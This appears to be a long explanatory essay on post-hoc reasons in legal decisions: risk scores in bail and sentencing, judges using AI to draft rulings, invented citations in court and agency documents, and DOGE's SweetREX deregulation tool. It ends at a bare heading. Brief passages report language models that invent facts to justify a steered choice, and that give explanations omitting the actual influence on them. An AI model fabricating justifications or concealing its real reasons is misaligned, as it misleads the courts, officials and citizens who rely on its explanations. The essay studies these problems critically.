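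The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a published formula to inform bail decisions. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the formula uses criminal history, the current charge and age, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. Each county sets a second formula that turns these results into a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore.

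### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him high on all three of its risk scores. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence.

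The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Horne ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested he was extremely likely to reoffend. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Horne refused, explaining that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the COMPAS report and that the score had only reinforced a conclusion other factors already supported.

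The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. Writing for the court, Bradley allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A COMPAS score also may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and reports must warn of the tool's limits, including its secret formula and concerns about racial disparities. The court accepted Horne's account and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

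### Cited, but not decisive

Horne had cited the score as a reason against probation, but the sentence survived partly because the score had supposedly made no difference. If Horne was right that the score did not affect the sentence, citing it could only make the sentence look better founded. That would be legitimation theater if it made anyone more willing to accept the sentence, but nobody measured this. It didn't persuade Loomis, whose lawyer conceded that there would have been no challenge if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who is swayed by a score and doesn't mention it may therefore be safer on appeal than one who cites a score that changed nothing.

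In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. But a factor that a judge weighs must be able to change the outcome of a close case. The law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, all else being equal, a high score will make a person much less likely to avoid prison. The ruling lets judges use low scores to send prison-bound offenders to alternatives. If two defendants differ only in their scores and the low score keeps one of them out of prison, the high score is part of the reason the other goes to prison.

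"Determinative" may mean only "sufficient on its own." On that reading, a score can change the sentence in a close case as long as the judge has other good reasons for the sentence. The rule is coherent and prevents a judge from imprisoning someone on a score alone. But following it doesn't show whether the score changed the outcome, because the same factors can support many different sentences. For example, Loomis's two charges carried a maximum of 17 and a half years.

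Horne's statement doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns what would have happened with no score, while the counterfactual test concerns what would have happened with a low one. A judge who would impose the same sentence without any report might hesitate if a report called the defendant low risk. Horne also made the statement at a time when acknowledging the score's influence could have helped Loomis win a new hearing. People are often wrong about what influenced them, even when they have nothing to defend.

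### Half the hearings in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and officials in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA at the first hearing after an arrest. At this hearing, a court official called a commissioner chooses mainly between a signature bond, which lets the person leave jail without paying up front, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release.

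*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that employees numbered cases in the order they arrived. The commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. Hearings lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner usually mentioned the printout, if there was one, when announcing the decision, and if nobody had mentioned it, a court employee often did. This made everyone in the room, including the defendant, aware of the score.

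Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 of these cases. Their counts show how often commissioners imposed cash bail:

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
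| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

The bottom row shows little overall effect because the printout moved decisions in opposite directions, toward cash bail when the tool recommended cash and away from it when the tool recommended a signature bond. Decisions matched the recommendation 69.9 percent of the time without the printout and 75.5 percent with it, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. The printout therefore seems to have changed at least five or six decisions in every 100. The number could be higher, because any decisions that moved away from the recommendation would cancel out some of those that moved toward it.

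The same counts give a rough estimate of how often the PSA's advice supported cash bail without causing it. If the printout never pushed a commissioner away from its recommendation, then 43.3 of every 51.6 defendants who received cash bail after the commissioner saw a recommendation for it, or about five in six, would have received it anyway. The commissioner could have cited the PSA in all of these cases, but only about one in six depended on it. The estimate is imprecise because, with a sample of this size, the true difference between the two rates (43.3 and 51.6 percent) could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points.

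The full trial also showed a clear effect on people the tool rated as risky. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people with a risk score of 5 for new crimes, 45 percent received signature bonds when the printout was available and 58 percent when it was not.

These changes did not noticeably improve any of the outcomes the county cared about. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it, and there was no significant difference in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues suggest this was likely because the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well, and because the type of bail seemed to affect the behavior of only about 5 percent of those arrested.

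Ben-Michael and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing errors. A court never learns what someone who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But because cases were randomly assigned, the groups with and without the printout should contain about the same share of people who would have reoffended. The researchers could therefore compare the groups' error rates by counting how many people with signature bonds did and did not reoffend. Although the score was an input to some decisions, the printout made no significant difference to the accuracy of decisions. Following the tool every time would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

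### What the commissioner believed

The final report found no effect from the PSA printout on missed hearings, new crimes or time in jail. Jason Hanson, the commissioner who ran most of the hearings, had told the researchers in December 2019 that the PSA was "the best tool I have" and improved his decisions. He said he would be "astonished" if the printout turned out to have no effect on those outcomes.

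Hanson also said that he paid little attention to the violence flag. In the first year of the trial, however, 15 percent fewer people with a flag received a signature bond when the printout was available. This doesn't prove Hanson wrong, because the trial varied the whole printout at once and can't show which part made the difference. Greiner and colleagues point out that people with a flag often have long criminal histories, which the printout set out more clearly than the ordinary file did.

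The trial can still answer the causal question better than Hanson or Horne could. An official decides each case only once, with or without the score, and has to imagine the alternative. The trial made that comparison possible by creating two groups of cases that were alike in age, race, gender, charges and risk scores. Any difference in decisions between the groups had to come from the printout or from chance, and the researchers could calculate how likely chance was to produce it. They did not have to rely on the official's honesty or memory of what had mattered.

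Two problems with the method would probably make the printout's effect look smaller than it was. Hanson said that as he got used to the tool, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in cases without a printout. A defendant who was arrested again could also be assigned to the other group. A related trial in four Utah counties avoided the second problem by assigning each defendant to one group for all their arrests, according to *Triage Score* (2026).

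Like Horne's statement, the trial compares decisions made with a score to decisions made without one. Reversing a score, such as from high to low, might well change more decisions than withholding it. To test this, researchers would have had to give commissioners false scores for real defendants, which would be hard to justify.

The trial also measures average effects, while a defendant wants to know about one decision. PBS Wisconsin described a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defense wanted a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and chose to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment." The score may well have decided that case, but average effects can't confirm it. Courts could get better evidence on single cases by having judges write down a provisional decision before they see the score. Any later change would be on record,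 although judges might become reluctant to change what they had written.

Dane County ended the experiment before it knew the results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, after which there was no longer a comparison group without the printout. The researchers had measured the printout's effects on decisions, crime and jail time, but these results don't show whether hearing the score read out made defendants more likely to accept the decision.

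### Selective use in Virginia and Kentucky

Judges elsewhere have also followed risk scores in some cases and not in others. Virginia introduced the scores for felony sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges there changed their sentences in response to the scores but departed from the scores' recommendations in systematic ways. An earlier version of the study reported longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores, though judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Virginia had no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

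Judges who use risk scores selectively may still understand them. A risk score estimates future crime, but a sentence also has to reflect how much punishment a person deserves. For example, a judge might be lenient with a 19-year-old because of their age, even though youth often raises a risk score.

In 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, according to The Intercept (2020). In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effect of such a rule depends heavily on how judges use the scores.

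Studies like these need more assumptions than the Dane County trial because other things may change when a state introduces a score. Kentucky adopted its rule as part of a larger reform meant to reduce incarceration. Dane County also changed several bail practices around the time it introduced the PSA, and Greiner and colleagues warn that this would have made a before-and-after comparison difficult. The trial avoided the problem because the other reforms applied to cases with and without the printout.

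According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky had calculated risk scores since 1976, and a 2011 law added recommendations that judges not require money from lower-risk defendants. This history allows a comparison that the Wisconsin trial could not make. In a study the Fed describes, the economist Alex Albright compared decisions before and after the change for people above and below the cutoff, and found that the recommendation increased bail without money by 50 percent. Judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

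The recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant's risk, because the score already existed. Albright's explanation is that if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the decision is easier to defend when the state's own system recommended it. Decisions depended on the recommendation, so it was not legitimation theater, but it seems to have changed them by making leniency easier to justify to other people.

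## Judgments drafted by AI after the outcome is decided

Judges see a risk score before they decide, but they can also use a language model afterward to write the explanation for a decision they have already made. According to Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes decides a case first and then has AI draft the ruling, in areas of law he knows particularly well.

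The reasons in such a ruling may still be the judge's real ones. Rodriguez says he does his own preparation and treats AI as an extra set of eyes. If he tells the model why he ruled as he did and it writes up that explanation, the published reasons are the ones he acted on. If he tells it only who won, the model has to supply the reasons, and they are a post-hoc rationalization even if they are all sound.

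### How many judges do this

Rodriguez is also a co-author of the best available survey. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in four types of federal court in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily, and 38.4 percent never did. The 110 who answered a question about specific tasks gave these replies, among others:

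| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as opinions | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The 1.8 percent who draft filed documents with AI are two people. A sample this small is compatible with a true figure of up to about 6 percent, even if the judges who replied were typical. Jaitley and colleagues also didn't ask whether judges decided the case before requesting a draft, so the survey doesn't show how many follow Rodriguez's order of work.

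The figure may be too low, because judges may not want to admit to the practice and don't always know what their law clerks do. They reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves for nearly every task, and a few wrote that they weren't sure whether their staff used it. About a third allow AI in their chambers, though often not for drafting. One judge who lets clerks use it for research added, "we make the decision. We write the opinions."

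### A school dispute in Johannesburg

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the High Court of South Africa had to decide what to do about a ruling whose written reasons were partly fictitious. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. In December 2025 an acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge, turned him down and ordered that the children stay. The written reasons followed more than five weeks later.

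The father's application for leave to appeal would normally have suspended the order. In a second judgment in March 2026, which contained the errors, the acting judge refused him leave and put the order into effect in the meantime. Putting it into effect required exceptional circumstances, irreparable harm to the children if the order stayed suspended, and no irreparable harm to the father if it didn't.

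Lawyers for both parents agreed on 11 errors, although the table in the appeal ruling lists 12. Some errors gave a real case the wrong reference, and others attributed a quotation from somewhere else to a real case. The acting judge also cited a case that does not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. He credited some of the false references to the mother's lawyer, who had never supplied them.

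None of the three appeal judges found that the acting judge had used AI. Judge Wright, with Judge Mahosi agreeing, held that the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the *Lubbe* case, but made no finding because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. Broughton (2026), in *Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible Ai 'Hallucinations' in Judgment*, calls all 11 errors hallucinations, meaning things an AI system made up. That goes too far, since a careless person can also attach the wrong reference to a real case.

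Opperman wrote that a judgment must reflect the judge's own considered view, and that other people must be able to find and check the law in it. If she had been able to conclude that the reasoning was AI-generated and "the true decision maker was a machine," she would have held that the father had been denied his constitutional right to a hearing before a court.

That sentence contains two conditions, and a judge who decides alone and then has AI draft the judgment meets only the first. Opperman lists "drafting support" among the uses that courts abroad generally accept, provided the judge checks the output, but she also writes that judges cannot delegate their duty to reason. Using AI to write the reasons for a human decision falls somewhere between accepted drafting support and delegating that duty, and she did not have to say where.

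The father's lawyer accepted that the errors did not make the order void, but argued that the appeal judges should decide the question again using real law. Opperman did so and reached the same result, so the father still lost. He was wealthy, he had brought on the crisis by stopping the fee payments, and a change of school would harm the children.

Wright had reached that result for different reasons. He read "exceptional" to cover anything important enough to the children, while Opperman thought this conflicted with a higher court's view that the circumstances must be out of the ordinary. The same order therefore has three sets of reasons. The first relies partly on invented law, and the other two differ on what "exceptional" means.

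Nobody knows whether the acting judge would have decided differently if he had read the real cases. The appeal judges didn't need to know, because their question was only whether the order was right. The Wisconsin court reasoned similarly when it upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that other factors supported it. Government agencies often have a stricter duty to give their real reasons.

Opperman sent her opinion to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers, because she saw apparent professional misconduct. She chose that body because an acting judge remains an enrolled lawyer while serving, whereas the commission that disciplines judges has no clear way to sanction someone whose temporary appointment has ended.

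### The stricter rule in India

Four weeks earlier, the Supreme Court of India had taken the opposite approach to a similar problem in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal had relied on six precedents. Three did not exist, and the tribunal had attributed nonexistent passages to the other three. An appeal tribunal had repeated the list without noticing the errors.

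The Supreme Court said that such a ruling is "no decision in the eyes of the law," whether or not the fake material affected the outcome. It set both rulings aside and sent the case back without expressing a view on who should win. Opperman quoted this passage but did not follow it.

Under the Indian rule, a court doesn't have to guess what caused a decision, which is an advantage when the only witness is the judge. But in the Johannesburg case, the rule would have meant reopening, in the middle of the school year, the question of where two children went to school, because of errors that, in the appeal judges' view, made no difference to the right answer.

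Both approaches also depend on someone spotting a false citation. A fluent draft that cites only real cases would attract no attention in either country, even if the judge had done nothing but choose the winner. Such drafts will probably become more common, since legal research companies now design their tools to link each answer to real cases.

### The hunch

Joseph Hutcheson, also a federal trial judge in Texas, described an order of work similar to Rodriguez's in a 1929 article, *The Judgment Intuitive*. In hard cases, he studied the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch about who should win. He then worked out the reasoning for the opinion, to justify the hunch to himself and get it past his critics.

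Legal realists, the American judges and scholars who wanted to describe what courts really do, emphasized accounts like this one. If Hutcheson was right, a machine that drafts the opinion takes over only the work that never decided the case. People who object to AI-written reasons would then also have to object to many human-written ones.

The usual reply is that writing an opinion tests the hunch. Judges say that some opinions "won't write," meaning that a judge who tries to justify the result finds a contrary precedent or a fact that doesn't fit, and changes the outcome. Jerome Frank, himself a leading realist, observed as an appeals judge in *United States v. Forness* (1942) that a strong impression of the facts often gives way when a judge tries to put it on paper.

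If that is true, reasons can be an input to a decision even though the judge writes them afterward, and even if the need to give them has never forced a different outcome. Hutcheson's own account allows for this, because a hunch that can't satisfy the critics may not stand.

How often judges change their decision while writing the opinion is much harder to establish. The evidence is mostly judges' reports about their own thinking, and psychologists have found such reports unreliable. Readers also can't tell from a published opinion whether its author first tried to write the opposite one.

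### When either result will write

A language model mostly removes the resistance a judge feels when writing. It will draft a competent justification for a ruling in favor of either the landlord or the tenant. In experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues, models steered into a different choice usually offered some justification for it, often by inventing facts.

A hypothetical example shows how this could lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose a judge's hunch is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. When writing unaided, the judge can't write a satisfactory opinion supporting the hunch in 6 of those 10 cases and in 2 of the 90 where the hunch was right, and switches sides each time. That leaves 6 wrong decisions, 4 from wrong hunches the judge kept and 2 from right ones the judge abandoned. If a model can write a satisfactory opinion for all 100 hunches, all 10 wrong ones become decisions unless the judge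 catches them while reading the draft.

So a lot depends on how well judges read. One judge in the federal survey worried about editing an employee's work and missing a nuance that would have been obvious to someone doing the work personally, and thought AI multiplied the risk. Rodriguez's habit of using AI drafts only in familiar areas helps, because an expert's initial hunch is more likely to be right and an expert is more likely to notice a missing precedent, but familiar material is also easy to skim.

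American judges have long had law clerks draft opinions, so judges often haven't had to work through the writing themselves. But a clerk who can't write a sound opinion for the chosen outcome can tell the judge. A model may do this too if the judge asks it to look for problems, but a simple request for a draft doesn't include that instruction.

A judge could go further and have the model write the best opinion for each side. One judge in the survey, though very concerned about AI, suggested a version of this in which AI would propose alternative conclusions after the judge and clerks had reached an answer. If the draft for the losing side is just as convincing, the judge learns that a fluent draft isn't evidence of a correct decision and has to work out which draft misstates the law or the record. This might even be a better test than whether the judge can write the opinion, since a judge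 may also struggle to write because of tiredness.

The test is therefore probably lost when a judge just orders a draft for the chosen winner, but a judge who wants to restore it can. To measure the difference, an experiment could have judges record a provisional decision on the same case files, then have half write their own reasons and half edit a machine's draft. Researchers would count how many in each group changed their decision.

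### What courts allow

In September 2026, Quebec's four levels of court together announced the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines are formally recommendations, but their wording on reasons is firm. Judges must not use generative AI to formulate the reasons for a decision, and should not use it even to correct the language of a draft judgment. This applies even if the judge has already decided the case, so Rodriguez's practice would go against the guidelines.

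An optional checklist asks judges to confirm that they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of that analysis. Such a record would be useful evidence in a case like the one in Johannesburg, where nobody could tell what the acting judge had thought before he wrote.

Quebec judges may still consider using AI for some descriptive tasks, such as arranging facts they have already identified into a timeline. Only the judge may decide which facts matter. That would seem to rule out another technique Rodriguez described to Wu, in which he uploads the evidence in a discrimination case and asks AI to pick out statements that appear discriminatory. He does this before deciding the case, so it could influence the outcome more than a draft written afterward.

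The Superior Court of Quebec had recently been more permissive. Several of its judges were already using AI tools without oversight, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), and the court responded with a supervised trial. Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, reported that about 20 judges could use AI for tasks including drafting judgments, but not to decide cases. In March 2026, a newspaper found references to nonexistent cases in a Quebec decision, which made the work on common rules more urgent, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), Dmitry Shniger complains that the courts listed prohibitions without explaining how to use the technology properly.

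The Los Angeles County Superior Court permits more. In March 2026 it announced a one-year trial of a tool from the company Learned Hand, limited for now to certain civil motions. Samantha Jessner, a judge testing the tool, told Wu that she uses AI to help draft rulings. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida court running its own trial, described starting from a draft and then adding relevant facts, case law and findings. Both say that they make the decisions themselves. But a judge who works in Patterson's order sees what looks like a finished ruling before adding some of the findings that are supposed to support it, and has to watch for any that don't fit.

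## Laws that demand the reasons actually used

The appeal judges in Johannesburg upheld an order because they thought it was right, even though it rested partly on invented law. American courts rarely do this for a federal agency. They judge its decision on the reasons it gave at the time, not on better reasons its lawyers think of later.

### Reasons given at the time

The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1943. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was reviewing plans to reorganize a utility company, the company's managers bought preferred stock, hoping to exchange it for shares in the new company. The SEC refused to allow the exchange, reasoning that courts had long barred people in positions of trust from such dealings. The Supreme Court found that the old cases did not prohibit the managers'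 purchases. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency's experience with reorganizations justified the refusal, but the justices would not consider this argument because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the decision.

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the SEC, which refused the managers again, this time citing its experience. The Court upheld that refusal in 1947, so better reasons did not change the outcome for the managers. A court applying *Chenery* checks whether the agency itself acted on the reasons under review, regardless of whether better ones would change the outcome.

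Those reasons also have to be adequate. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned the highway safety agency's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency argued that manufacturers would choose belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under the Court's test, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to pass as expert judgment.

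A post-hoc rationalization can satisfy both rules. *Chenery* holds an agency to the reasons it gave when it announced its decision, but officials may have made up their minds long before. Suppose they decide in January to repeal a rule, have a language model write a justification in May, and publish both in June. The justification is on time under *Chenery*, and if it is thorough, it will probably also pass the *State Farm* test.

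### The census question

The Supreme Court considered a justification of this kind in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data in December 2017 to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Several states and advocacy groups sued, fearing that households with noncitizens would not respond and that their areas would lose federal money and seats in Congress.

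The government's first set of documents fitted Ross's account. Then, in June 2018, Ross added a memo conceding that he had begun considering the question soon after taking office and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The trial judge ordered the government to complete the record and let the challengers question officials. The new evidence gave a different order of events:

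1. Ross took office in early 2017 and soon asked his staff about a citizenship question.
2. In May 2017 he wrote that he was "mystified" that nobody had acted on his "months old request." An aide replied that they needed the Justice Department to ask for the question.
3. The aide tried the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office within the Justice Department. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and neither made the request.
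4. Ross contacted the attorney general himself, and the Justice Department agreed to help.
5. The department sent its letter in December 2017, drawing on material from Ross's own staff. It then declined to meet Census Bureau experts who wanted to discuss other ways to get the data.

Steps 3 and 4 come close to a counterfactual test. If a request from another department had been an input to the decision, a refusal should have ended or at least slowed the effort, but Commerce kept looking for someone who would make the request.

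The Supreme Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived," and sent the decision back to the department. The government soon dropped the question because it had to print the forms. A different majority of five held in the same case that Ross could reasonably have added the question on the evidence before him. The stated reason could have supported the decision, which failed because that reason was not the real one. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate explanation.

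The Court did not say what Ross's real reason was, and it didn't have to. The psychologists who switched the photographs could likewise rule out some explanations without knowing why anyone preferred a face.

Few challengers will get this far. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts can't reject a stated reason just because officials also had unstated ones. Courts also normally review only the agency's own documents, and challengers must make a strong showing of bad faith before they may question officials. The judge in the humanities grants case allowed such questioning only after finding the government's record incomplete.

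### Repealing rules with SweetREX

Language models make a thorough justification much easier to produce. In the summer of 2025, the Washington Post obtained a proposal by DOGE, the body that canceled the humanities grants, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the plan allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment.

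DOGE's tool, SweetREX, is named after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year university student. It ran mostly on Google's Gemini models, according to a Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. FedScoop describes slides presented at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that outlined how the tool would be used. It would analyze every HUD regulation and recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting it. Lawyers would then review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision.

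Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a less even process, in which the agency treated the tool's recommendations as presumptively correct and required staff who disagreed to justify themselves in writing. The reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), partly supports this account. Reviewers could type only in yellow spreadsheet cells and had to explain any change that differed from the examples provided "as you would to a co-worker." The model would then work the explanation into the draft. This is a lighter duty than defending every disagreement, but the guide also tells reviewers that the tool focuses on deletions.

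Even when staff make the final decision, disagreeing with the tool can take more work than agreeing. Suppose the tool recommends deleting 600 sections, and staff object to 50 of them. The file would contain human reasons for keeping those 50 and only the model's reasons for deleting the other 550. Repealing a rule, as the agency did in *State Farm*, needs a justification just as making one does, so the law requires reasons for the deletions.

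A HUD spokesperson said the aim was to add to staff judgment, not replace it, according to The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations*. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) draws on documents that use the phrase "regulation extermination." The tool looked for rules that imposed costs on private business, among other targets.

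The goal of repealing half of all rules determines how many must go, but not which ones. It gives reason to suspect that officials had settled the outcome in advance, but SweetREX's analysis could still have decided whether a particular rule was repealed. The most useful evidence would be what officials did when SweetREX recommended keeping a rule. If they repealed many of those rules anyway, its analysis mattered little.

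Senior officials at the Department of Transportation planned to have Gemini draft proposed rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds," according to reporting that Ascher and Lewis cite. Whether the stated reasons are true depends less on speed than on whether officials tell the model their reasons or only the result they want. The same applies to rulings that judges draft with AI.

### The health department's missing studies

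In August 2026 a federal judge ruled on a grant policy whose footnotes looked AI-generated. Congress funds local programs to reduce teen pregnancy and reserves most of the money for programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation." In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services published new conditions for these grants, requiring programs to include abstinence education and "body literacy," which the department defined as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. Two counties and two nonprofit groups sued.

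One of their lawyers checked seven articles the department had cited and reported that five could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be entirely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence. Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the notices cite studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support" the department's claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations." He did not find that anyone had used AI. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) overstates the ruling by reporting that the judge found the policy was built on nonexistent citations. The ruling was also preliminary, so its main conclusion is only that the policy is likely unlawful.

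That conclusion would probably have been the same without the footnotes. Cooper found that the department had used vague terms, ignored evidence against abstinence-only teaching, and changed its approach without acknowledging the change. In the notices, the department admitted a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the department from applying the policy while the case continues but did not restore grants the department had already ended.

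The opinion also illustrates *Chenery*. At the hearing, a government lawyer said that not all programs would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper replied that this might be sensible, but it came from the lawyer, not the department, whose notices required both.

The nonexistent studies probably had little to do with why the department adopted the policy, although an official might have believed a chatbot's summary of one. The department had already used the term "body literacy" in a notice in July 2025, almost a year earlier. Cooper didn't have to decide whether the studies influenced the policy, because under *State Farm* a judge can reject reasons for being bad without asking whether they were real. If the department had cited seven genuine and relevant articles, it would have been much harder to question its motives in this way.

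### Whether existing law is enough

Ascher and Lewis think that American law already rules out the most extreme uses of AI in rulemaking. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to consider the relevant material before adopting a rule, and an official who approves a model's proposal without thinking about it has arguably not done so. Courts also require agencies that use mathematical models to explain their assumptions and methods. Ascher and Lewis would extend this to language models, so an agency would have to explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used and why it trusted the results. They add that if an agency approves a model's work without scrutiny, a court could find its stated reason contrived, as in the census case.

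They call their analysis provisional and accept that agencies may never hand over as much work as the DOGE plan proposed. A former general counsel of DOGE has written that human lawyers and policy experts would still have to do substantial work.

In *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Arvind Salem is less confident. A model's explanation for its recommendation may not give the actual reason, so an agency that follows the recommendation may unknowingly rely on something the law forbids it to consider, such as race. Human officials can hide their reasons too, and courts deal with this by checking that the officials followed proper procedures. Salem argues that courts accept this compromise because they can't avoid human decision-makers, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI. Officials also take an oath, and whistleblower laws protect those who speak up.

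The experiments on language models support Salem's point about explanations. But Salem's claim that an agency cannot know exactly what a model considered makes the problem sound more hopeless than it is. The researchers who changed only the names on resumes found an influence that the models never mentioned. An agency could run the same kind of test before relying on a model, and the duty that Ascher and Lewis describe would give it a reason to do so.

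The disagreement is partly about different uses of AI. If a model only drafts the text for a decision officials made on their own grounds, hidden influences inside the model matter less, and the main risk is an invented rationale, which the census ruling already prohibits. If officials let the model choose the policy, nobody may know the real reason, and a rule against contrived reasons is hard to apply to officials who sincerely believe the ones they were given. In such a case, Ascher and Lewis would have to rely on the duty to deliberate, and they acknowledge that its limits are unsettled.

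### A credit check in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's top court explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer as not creditworthy. The customer asked how the agency had reached its rating. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, and the agency resisted, citing trade secrets. In 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had already met its duty to explain. The customer challenged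 that decision before another court in Vienna, which asked the EU court for guidance.

The EU court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

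This suggestion resembles the counterfactual test, but it applies to the facts about the person, not the written reasoning. For example, an agency might tell a customer that the assessment would have been favorable with two fewer missed payments. Anyone with access to the system could verify that by changing the number of missed payments and running the system again. A language model's written explanation of its own refusal would probably not be enough by itself, because such explanations often leave out what changed the decision.

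The right has limits, and the customer may not get the full explanation. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't replace this weighing with a blanket exclusion for trade secrets.

The right to this explanation also concerns decisions with serious effects that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A company therefore can't escape the rule by having an employee pass on the machine's decision. But the rule may not apply if an employee really weighs the score against other evidence, so the customer has to find out how much the score mattered to know whether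 they have the right.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

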